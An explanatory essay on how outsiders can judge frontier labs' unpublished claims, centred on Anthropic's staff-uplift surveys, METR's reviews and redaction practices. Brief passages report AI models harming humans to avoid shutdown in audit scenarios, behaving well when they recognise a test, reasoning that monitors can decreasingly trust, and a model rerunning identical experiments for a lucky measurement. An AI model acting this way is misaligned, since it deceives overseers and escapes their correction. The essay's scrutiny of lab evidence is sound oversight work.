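# Weighing unpublished internal findings from frontier AI labs

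## What an unpublished lab finding is and how much insiders know

Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that the two companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The article is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who also described the models as difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Readers could not try the models, look at the tests or ask the sources how they knew.

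An unpublished finding is a claim made in public while the supporting model, data or method stays wholly or partly hidden. These claims come from frontier labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models. An outsider is anyone who must judge the claim without the lab's private evidence. Much of that evidence comes from internal deployment, in which a lab's own staff use a model, often before it is released to the public and sometimes without it ever being released.

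The output of a secret model is not always an unpublished finding. Mills recalls that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can check a proof without the model that found it, but they could not use the proof to check a statement about how little help the model needed or how many attempts failed first.

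### Four kinds of claim

Some unpublished findings concern what an unreleased model can do. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model under the name Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said that its staff used the model heavily for coding and for generating data, that it brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, and that the gain did not match the earlier jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to the company's Mythos models. Anthropic had no current plans to release it and described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains with no intention of releasing. So outsiders will probably never test the claim. (A better-known example is Anthropic's statement in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security flaws on its own.)

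Labs also make claims about how safe a model is, mostly in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests and safeguards. A risk report argues that the risk from a lab's models stands at a stated level, and it often exists in a private version and a redacted public one. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rated the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue ends their makers did not intend, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain. Such brief ratings can leave out a good deal. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* relays that senior people at the company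 had argued on both sides of the decision to raise the level.

A lab may say how fast its research is moving. The size of "uplift", the usual term for how much AI assistance speeds up people's work, depends heavily on the definition used. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The Mythos Preview card reported gains above the previous trend, attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research, and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. Anthropic added that it held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Its February risk report had also addressed this question. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One weak point was a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected to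 the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that "based on internal results" he strongly expects that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems drive their own development. The essay does not give those results.

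People at a lab also cite alignment results in conversation or to support an opinion. (Alignment is the work of getting a model to do what its makers intend.) In January, Leike (2026) argued in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Jan Leike works on alignment at Anthropic, and his argument relies on results from there. The company's main measure is automated auditing. An auditing model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model under test can prevent only by harming humans, and tries to get that model to misbehave. A separate model judges the transcript. On this measure, Anthropic's September 2025 model did better than its May models, and its November model did better again. One failure, agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own turns against people, fell to "essentially 0".

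Leike concedes that the measure is very imperfect. A model might behave well because it recognises a test. Anthropic looked into that and judged the effect fairly minor, but Leike cannot speak for other companies' models. He also mentions an internal memo he wrote earlier in 2025, when the signs were worse, and says it "didn't age well", so readers learn of his worry only after he has dropped it.

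In September Pachocki used the same sort of evidence to argue for slowing down. OpenAI relies on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and Pachocki reported that the company's evaluations show it can rely on the method less and less. The two essays don't contradict each other, since they describe different labs and different measurements. But for the same reason, readers can't compare the results directly and will be tempted to believe whichever author sounded more convincing.

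### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders lack the model itself in the case of Model 2, and the data in the case of Pachocki's internal results. The essay gives a conclusion and a degree of confidence but no measurements. Leike gives more detail on the trend but only a line on the method: Anthropic dealt with agentic misalignment by adding some training examples, some prompts for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and some synthetic data for the reward model. Another lab could guess at the method from that description but could not replicate it.

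Redaction, the removal of specific information from a document before publication, sometimes covers a whole result. The table of contents in Anthropic's first Risk Report (2026) lists one appendix with only a note that it is redacted in place of a title. In the August report, the company redacted an entire incident. According to The Next Web, a Claude model that reviewed the report judged this incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic published the review and called its criticisms fair.

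Selective disclosure means publishing some results and withholding others according to what they show. Unlike redaction, it leaves no visible trace in a report. In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz assessed the same August document and was moderately reassured by how many mistakes the company had chosen to admit. His reassurance depended on the presumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers cannot verify from the report alone.

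Several kinds of people have to form a view anyway. *Model access for third-parties* (Nardo, 2026) counts among the outsiders evaluators such as METR, forecasters, grantmakers, academic labs, independent safety researchers and perhaps some government bodies. A grantmaker wants to know whether a lab has already solved the problem an applicant proposes to work on. An official may have to decide whether a company's assurance about a model is a good enough reason not to intervene. Journalists pass the problem on to their readers. Mills can weigh each source's job and motives, but a reader of the article learns only how many sources there were.

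### How far ahead insiders are

All this would matter little if lab staff knew only slightly more than everyone else. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to estimate the difference with a thought experiment. You can have either a crystal ball showing everything you will know *n* months from now, or a job at a frontier lab with the private information that comes with it. Shlegeris asks what value of *n* would make you indifferent between the two, counting only information that helps to make AI go well.

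Shlegeris estimates 2.5 months. The lab employees he asked gave a similar median, but there was no proper survey, and Shlegeris would like someone to run one. The figure is a considered guess, less precise than the decimal point suggests. It is also specific to Shlegeris, who talks to lab researchers all the time and hears the rumours, so a foundation officer or a civil servant without those contacts should expect a larger number.

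The estimate covers three areas, and Shlegeris thinks insiders have the largest advantage in the first, safety work and corporate attitudes. Employees know far more than outsiders about how their company trains a model to behave, what goes wrong and how colleagues react to bad news. For example, the labs have said very little about the details of character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, though at least one reader thought it was already fairly open. The advantage is smaller for knowledge of what models can do, and smallest for algorithms and architecture. This is partly because models whose weights anyone can download are not far behind the closed ones, which suggests that the labs have few decisive secrets. Shlegeris acknowledges that this comparison makes the open models look better than they should, since their makers probably trained them in part on the outputs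 of closed ones.

There have been important exceptions. OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, about seven months before releasing the model. It kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Anthropic, by contrast, published test results for Mythos Preview on April 7, six weeks after its staff began using it on February 24, according to the system card.

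The figures of seven, ten and one month measure different things, so they don't establish a steep fall. The GPT-4 figure runs from the end of pretraining to public release. The o1 figure starts in November 2023, the earliest date at which Shlegeris can place the project. The Mythos figure ends with a document because Anthropic had not made the model generally available and did not plan to at that point. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since said that the company saw the first results that gave it confidence in the reasoning approach in mid-2023, more than a year before o1 came out in September 2024. Ten months may still be fair for o1 itself, since those early results were not a finished model. But the idea behind o1 stayed private for longer, and outsiders could date it properly only after Pachocki spoke about it.

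Knowing about a model even six weeks before the public does can matter. Anthropic issued its first Risk Report in February 2026, and the most capable model it covered was Claude Opus 4.6. That month, Anthropic's staff started working with Mythos Preview, which the company described in April as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6.

Some objections to the estimate would raise it. One reader replied to Shlegeris's post that passively receiving a lab's information is worth less than being able to run your own experiments there. Another wrote that people inside a lab work on an idea for years before the lab knows it will succeed. A third objection would lower the estimate, because employees who are sure they hold the secret to something may ignore outside research on it. Shlegeris's own examples partly support this last objection. ChatGPT's reception seems to have surprised the people who built it,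 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was better than most staff at American labs had expected.

Shlegeris expected the gap to shrink and then widen. Competition was forcing labs to release models soon after finishing them, and OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. But if one lab gets far ahead because its models speed up its own research, it will have less reason to release them, and gossip may stop too. Labs also earn more from finished products than from raw access to a model, and the products reveal less about the underlying model. Two months of foresight would matter more if models were speeding up research, because more would happen in that time.

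Cleo Nardo makes the last point with arithmetic in an essay published on July 1. If *U*(*t*) is the uplift from the best internal model at time *t*, outsiders who get models after a delay *d* have *U*(*t* − *d*), and the insiders' advantage is the ratio *U*(*t*) / *U*(*t* − *d*). For a fixed delay, this ratio stays constant if uplift grows exponentially and rises if uplift grows faster than that. Nardo takes figures from a forecast, the AI Futures model. With a three-month delay, insiders in June 2028 would work at 2.8 times normal speed and outsiders at roughly 2 times, a ratio of 1.4. By May 2029 the speeds would be 1,700 and 84 times normal, a ratio of about 20. Nardo expects these numbers to overstate the gap, since outsiders do much of their work in fields where AI helps less than it does in software.

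Delay is only one of five causes that Nardo lists. Labs may never release their best models, which Nardo ranks as the most serious cause. They may also add safeguards to public versions that do not apply to staff, charge more than outsiders can pay, or withhold the fine-tuning that gets the most out of a model. Nardo guessed that public models would trail the best internal ones by three to six months.

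Events since May fit a widening gap better than a shrinking one. Nardo noted that at the end of June the public could not buy the most powerful internal models at any price. Anthropic has since released strong models, including Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but it has kept Model 2 for its own staff. Mills's sources describe a debate inside both companies about reserving future frontier models for internal deployment, though that report is itself an unpublished finding and therefore limited evidence. The 2.5-month figure is an average over everything an insider learns, so a particular claim may reach the public next week or stay private for a year.

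### Insider access comes in parts

So far "insider" has meant an employee, but a lab job combines several things that a person could have separately. The job gives access to a model's weights, training data, test results and incident reports. It also provides computing power and unrestricted use of the newest model. An employee may know which techniques the lab uses and what it plans to train next, and the lab's leaders may listen to them. The job also brings constraints, including a confidentiality agreement, shares in the company and friends who would take criticism badly.

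Few employees have the whole bundle, because labs divide information internally. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway, but not all the way, from that of a well-connected outside researcher to that of the chief executive. Staff at one lab are also outsiders to every other lab. Knowing that a claim comes from "someone at OpenAI" is therefore of little use without knowing which parts of the bundle that person has. An engineer who trains models every day may have seen none of the security incidents, but still has a financial interest in the lab through owning shares.

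Some people outside the labs have part of the access that insiders have, including academics who collaborate with a lab and third-party evaluators, a few of whom work embedded among its staff. Their access varies in kind as well as amount. Nardo separates permission to study a model from permission to use it for one's own research, and an evaluator can have one without the other. In the discussion under Nardo's essay, a participant reported that the evaluator Apollo Research did not have access to a version of Anthropic's Fable without its strict limits on AI research. A researcher at METR, another evaluator, said there that METR could probably share some facts about its own access, but did not remember the exact policy.

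Labs largely choose which parts of insider status go together. Granting them separately makes security harder because a lab then has many boundaries to police instead of one, but labs that already divide information among their own employees have some practice at this. Partial insiders are useful for judging claims because they can see some of the evidence without owning shares in the lab. The terms of their access determine how much they may tell others.

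## Establishing what is claimed and what it rests on

Before deciding whether to believe a lab's unpublished finding, readers should work out exactly what the lab has claimed, which they can do without private access. Readers often mistake one quantity for another or assume that the lab's evidence covers more than it does. They can catch most of these errors in five steps.

1. Write the claim as a sentence that could be false. It needs a date, a group of people or models, and a comparison.
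2. Name the quantity, and compare it with the one you care about.
3. Find the evidence that the lab cites for that sentence, leaving aside whatever else is in the same document.
4. List what is missing, such as the number of people asked, the wording of the question or the method behind an estimate.
5. Ask what result would have led the lab to say the opposite.

Labs seldom give readers enough information to judge whether test results support a lab's conclusions about safety. In 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published results from tests for dangerous capabilities, mostly without explaining why those results supported their conclusions. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI placed its models just short of its high-risk threshold and did not say what result would have put them over it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind gave scores on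 six multiple-choice biology and chemistry tests without saying how a human expert would have done.

Small scoring choices can also greatly change a result. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it later allowed the model several attempts at each task instead of one, the score rose to about 0.72.

Anthropic's figures on staff productivity are a good example to work through, because the company has published more about them than labs usually do and informed readers still disagree about what they mean.

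### What "4x" could mean

In the Mythos Preview system card of April 2026, Anthropic reported surveying technical staff on the uplift they got from the model, relative to no AI assistance. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean (an average that is less affected by very high answers) "on the order of 4×". The company said this was consistent with its own experience of the model. In a reply published by Redwood Research the same month, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that "productivity uplift" could mean several very different things.

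A serial uplift of 4x means that AI is as useful to a company as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, with no AI. A parallel uplift of 4x means that AI is as useful as growing the company to four times its size by adding people with similar skills and knowledge but no AI. A given parallel uplift is worth much less than the same serial uplift, because four people can rarely finish in one week what one person would finish in four.

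A survey might also ask how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The answers tend to be large because AI changes which work people choose to do. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, reports that in April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. But Anthropic would not have spent four years on those fixes, so Claude did not save it four years of work.

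Finally, a lab may report the share of work that AI does. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Its leaders had publicly said 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. Greenblatt warns against concluding that if humans do only a tenth of the work, the company must be moving ten times as fast. Staff may spend much of their time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do, and it isn't clear how to count that time.

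The wording in the April card fits any of the first three meanings. The June essay is more specific, reporting that in a March poll of 130 people from across the research teams, the median respondent estimated producing around four times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI models, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". This is probably the same survey, though the card gives neither the number of respondents nor the median. The last clause was presumably meant to exclude work like the 800 fixes. The poll still measured people's estimates of their own output, which is not the same as the speed of the company.

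The claim can now be written as two different sentences that could be false. The first, "In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff believed that Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output", is almost certainly true. The second, "Mythos Preview quadrupled the output of Anthropic's research staff", is the one that matters, but Anthropic doesn't assert it. The company expects the true uplift in March to have been "somewhat lower", since many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or about the definition.

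Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess was a serial uplift of about 1.55x. If the uplift had really been 4x, Greenblatt's median forecast for AI that automates coding would have dropped from four years away to about 1.3 years.

### What the staff surveys asked

Anthropic had published similar figures before. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, 18 members of technical staff spent over two hours testing the model on their own research tasks and then estimated their productivity gain. Anthropic reported a median gain of 100% (2x) and a mean of 220% (3.2x). It had recruited most of the 18 from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its coding tool.

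Whether this was a good sample depends on the claim. Anthropic was trying to rule out that the model could replace a junior researcher, and if even the most enthusiastic users doubt that it can, their colleagues probably do too. But these users are also likely to gain the most from the model, so their median speedup is a poor estimate of the whole company's.

The next survey, in February 2026, asked 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6. *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, quotes the system card's results, which ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. The median stayed at 2x (100%) and the mean fell, although the model was newer and better. This can be expected from samples this small, since a single answer of 700% among 16 people supplies about 44 of the 152 percentage points in the mean.

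| Model | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | 2x | 3.2x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2x | 2.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 130 from research teams | about 4x | about 4x (geometric) |

Anthropic did say what would have changed its conclusion about Opus 4.5. It would not have ruled out the dangerous level of capability if the median estimate had been 3x or more, or if at least half the participants had thought the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. The choice of the median mattered, because the mean was above 3x.

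Five months later, the median for Mythos Preview was about 4x, so the survey could no longer have ruled out the danger under the November threshold of 3x. Anthropic had warned that its thresholds would probably change, and by April it was instead applying its threshold of two years' progress in one. It estimated that reaching this threshold would require uplift about ten times larger than what it observed, which implies a threshold somewhere near 40x. There may be good reasons for the difference, since the 3x threshold was only meant to trigger closer scrutiny. An outsider who had recorded the November threshold would at least have known to ask for those reasons.

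### Developers who felt faster

All of these figures are self-reports, which there is reason to distrust. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower.

The developers in that trial used tools from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so it isn't evidence that AI slows programmers down in late 2026. It is still evidence about how well people judge their own speed, but it may not apply fully to Anthropic's staff. Some of the error came from inexperience with AI, and they have had plenty of practice.

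METR could not repeat the trial with better models because developers by then wanted to use AI so much that a randomized comparison was no longer feasible, which is a sign that the tools had become useful. Between February and April 2026, METR instead surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work. They reported a median change of 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work (METR, 2026).

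METR asked about value in its survey because respondents commonly think in terms of speed. A researcher can use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. METR therefore expects changes in speed to overstate changes in value. Its figures and Anthropic's 4x don't contradict each other, because they come from different people answering different questions, mostly about different models. But they suggest that an outsider estimating value should start with a figure well below 4x.

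### METR's review of the February report

A survey matters more when a lab uses it to support a safety claim. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument relied mainly on the 16-person survey. METR, which had obtained the survey questions privately, examined how far the survey could support the argument.

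Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five by direct message and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question again, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from its updated review.

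The other fifteen answers were weaker than they sounded. The question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people enter their own percentage.

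METR also thought the framing could have pushed answers down. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for "ruling out or in" the relevant risk level, and the label on the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw summaries of those exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, so it rated this problem as minor. However, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher quoted in the newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw a clear potential for groupthink and social pressure.

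The next system card gives some support for these doubts. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a separate survey of 18 people on the model's strengths and limitations. One thought that the model was already a drop-in replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of further work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, but this time it held none. Before any follow-up, about five out of 16 people had given the worrying answers for Opus 4.6, compared with five out of 18 for Mythos Preview, which the company considered a striking leap. The questions may have differed slightly, but a survey whose results barely change after a leap of that size is not measuring much.

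METR also raised an objection that no survey could resolve. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but AI could speed up progress dramatically before reaching that point. If it took over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans still chose the direction, the same risks could follow.

METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It cited its own evaluations and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any risky field. METR said it would likely have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. An outsider should judge the argument and the conclusion separately, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But METR had this outside evidence because Opus 4.6 was on sale. Claims about a model that a lab uses only internally can't be checked against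 months of public use.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Suppose that the 4x were a true serial uplift. AI progress would still not go four times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Greenblatt uses a simple formula in which *L* is the serial uplift and *C* is the factor by which experiment compute has grown:

speed of AI research = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of research. If only labour gets faster, *C* stays at 1 and a 4x uplift multiplies research speed by 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Greenblatt attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge. The overall speed of progress is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75x. By the same arithmetic, doubling overall progress requires a serial uplift of about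 5.3x.

The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt also considers 0.7 or 0.3 for labour somewhat plausible. The answer depends heavily on the choice, since a 4x uplift gives about 2.1x overall with 0.7, which is more than a doubling, but only 1.3x with 0.3.

Anthropic must have used something quite different to arrive at roughly 40x. In Greenblatt's formula, a serial uplift of 40x would speed up overall progress more than fivefold. For 40x to produce only a doubling, the exponent on labour has to be about 0.25, even after allowing for the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. That is below the range Greenblatt finds plausible.

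Anthropic has not published the calculation, and the sentence in the system card could mean two very different things. Anthropic may have a model of AI progress that is much less sensitive to labour than the public ones, in which case Greenblatt wants it to publish the model or let third parties review it. Or it may have meant that progress will double when its survey gives an answer of 40x, knowing that the survey mostly captures impressions.

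### Eight times as much code

The June essay reports that Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as before, a figure that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. It gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another, and Fortune (2026) reported it as the period before 2025. Code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so the 2024 and pre-2025 baselines are equivalent. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, since output had reached 2.5 times the old level by the end of that year.

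The essay also attributes the increase to "the typical engineer". Kwa (2026) points out in a note on METR's website that the ratio compares averages and does not describe the median contributor. A careful version would be that merged lines of code per active contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 were eight times the 2021–2024 level, counting as active anyone who had contributed in the previous twelve months.

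Anthropic concedes that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa tried to work out how large an overstatement. The simplest version treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, weighted by the share of time that each took before AI:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

If coding took half of a researcher's time, β is 0.5. If AI helps only with code, the second term stays the same, and eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8, which is an estimate of serial uplift.

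Kwa repeated the calculation with different assumptions about how well extra code can make up for less time spent on other work, such as deciding what to run, and the result changed little. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time away from coding. The eightfold increase in code then implies a very large gain in coding speed, around 23x in one case, and the hours this frees for other work still bring the uplift to 2.75x. If code is a good substitute, researchers will code nearly all day, so a smaller gain in speed explains the same amount of code, and the uplift is near 3.1x. This stability is partly luck, because the formula is least sensitive to the degree of substitution when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to the eightfold increase used here.

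It also depends on researchers dividing their time to make the most research progress. If other work were a strict bottleneck, code output could never more than double, so Kwa takes the eightfold increase as proof that there is no strict bottleneck. But someone already convinced of the bottleneck could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing a lot of code that nobody needs, perhaps because writing it has become fun.

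Wordiness is the most obvious problem with counting lines. METR's early trial gives a rough measure of it. Among the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI allowed, code written with AI allowed was about 1.83 times as long (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves a real increase of about 4.4x, and the square root of that is about 2.1. When Kwa also allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, the range was 1.84x to 2.08x.

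Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, so a switch from human code to wordier AI code can't account for the rest. Kwa's central estimate is a serial uplift of about 2.5x. Any help AI gives with work other than coding would raise the uplift. For example, a 1.3x speed-up in that work turns 2.8x into 3.2x.

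The note says at the top that others at METR disagree. Nate Rush found a 2x uplift plausible but thought that Kwa had moved too far based on a single metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x "and then the argument falls apart". Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6x. Rush was also more worried about which people the average covers, reasonably, because faster work on products would raise the count without speeding up research.

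Some evidence on low-value work comes from an earlier study of Anthropic's own staff, in which the company classed 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as small fixes that people would usually put off. This is far below half, but it is a share of tasks rather than lines, and it excludes other kinds of marginal code. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement without revealing research secrets by taking samples of human and AI code, removing every line that doesn't affect what the programs do, and publishing how much shorter each sample became.

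None of these estimates contradicts Anthropic's statement that it was well short of doubling its pace of progress. Kwa applied Greenblatt's formula to the 2.8x uplift and got a 1.77x research speedup. This is close to Greenblatt's 1.75x only by coincidence, because Kwa's number covers research alone and starts from a 2.8x uplift, while Greenblatt's covers all AI progress and starts from 4x. Converting the 2.8x uplift to overall progress the way Greenblatt converts the 4x gives about 1.5x.

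Kwa still found 1.77x alarming, because Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes. On these assumptions, reaching a doubling would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5x, which Kwa thinks basically requires AI to automate over 90% of coding. If compute also grew eightfold in the meantime, research would be running about five times as fast by the time the threshold was met, so the threshold is the wrong measure for someone worried about the total pace of AI development.

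### What would have changed Anthropic's answer

To test whether AI was accelerating progress, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into one capability score and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. This test did not rely on surveys or lines of code. If the rate had not increased, AI could not have been speeding up progress. But the recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two periods.

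The test could therefore no longer rule anything out, and Anthropic had to argue that AI was not the cause. One of its arguments was that the slope came from the help of older models, so even an acceleration caused by AI would not count against Mythos Preview. Greenblatt thought this was backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger model should be expected to speed it up more.

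Anthropic also reported that when it looked into early claims that the model had made major research contributions, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. In some cases, an apparent discovery was the model reliably carrying out a human's plan. The company acknowledged a bias, since it had followed up only on the favourable claims and might have missed contributions that nobody mentioned.

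Anthropic's most important reason was a judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the safety policy, that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic illustrated this with failures from daily use. In one, the model ran about 160 further experiments on identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. The examples lend the judgment some support, but Anthropic chose them and did not say what failure rate would have led it to the opposite conclusion. It gave much the same reason for Mythos 5.1, a later model, which it described as still "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

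Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances that explained the jump in capability, and they said they had made them without significant help from AI. This was the one part of the argument about causes that could have undermined it, since Anthropic would have had to reconsider if they had credited Claude. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public, because the details of the advances were sensitive.

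## Why labs withhold evidence and what the law makes them disclose

A company can call almost anything sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Labs also cite the security of their models, their users' privacy and the law. These are all good reasons to withhold some information, but they rarely justify withholding a whole finding.

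If a lab could have avoided the harm of disclosure by publishing a summary or a range, delaying publication, or showing the evidence to an outsider who agreed not to pass it on, its reason for secrecy explains only why it kept back the details. If none of these would have avoided the harm, the lab has shown a decent motive for secrecy, but its finding could still be wrong.

### The reasons labs give

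Of the reasons for withholding evidence, the risk of misuse is the easiest to accept when the evidence is a list of unpatched software flaws. In April, Anthropic could not publish every such flaw that Mythos Preview had found as proof of the model's ability, because attackers would have used them. Security researchers customarily report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish it once it is fixed or a set period has passed, often 90 days. The risk of misuse therefore justifies withholding each flaw only until then. It doesn't justify withholding the number of flaws, how serious they were or how many turned out to be false alarms.

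Biological results are harder to disclose because a pathogen can't be patched the way software can. A lab may have to withhold a working protocol permanently, but it can still publish a score. In 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for those without it. The scores showed roughly how much the model helped without giving readers a usable plan. However, readers could not tell whether the tasks included the steps that stop real attackers. An expert with private access to the details could judge that. Anthropic lists SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, among its evaluators.

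Anthropic made the largest redactions in the dispute over its research speed for fear of speeding up rivals. In November, it removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that the evaluator found most informative, saying the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

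This is a reasonable use of a private reader, because a description of a training method that worked could save a competitor months of failed experiments. But a competitor learns very little from a ratio, and in an episode from August, Anthropic withheld more about a ratio than this reason justified. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought the true figure was probably lower, but said it might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

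Anthropic could have published a range, "about two, possibly more", without revealing how it trains its models. That would have shown outsiders that the estimate was close to a doubling, the level at which the company's safety policy called for more caution. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

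Protecting trade secrets overlaps with avoiding helping rivals, but a company guards trade secrets for its own benefit, while it says that not accelerating other developers benefits everyone else. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave both kinds of reason, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. Readers could not tell which reason had decided the matter.

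Either reason can justify withholding how a model was built. Both are weak reasons for withholding how it behaved in a test, since customers will discover some of that behaviour after release. Sometimes the two kinds of information are hard to separate. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning, partly to keep competitors from training on it. Users saw a summary written by a model instead, and could not check what it left out.

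A lab also has to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them has the model. It therefore has good reason to hide where the weights are stored, who can reach them and how the defences work. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post from January 2025, concedes that even hiding a model's existence gives some protection. But a lab can admit that its defences have vulnerabilities without revealing where they are. METR has publicly reported two exercises, each lasting about three weeks, that both found new vulnerabilities. One covered Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and the other covered OpenAI's internal monitoring.

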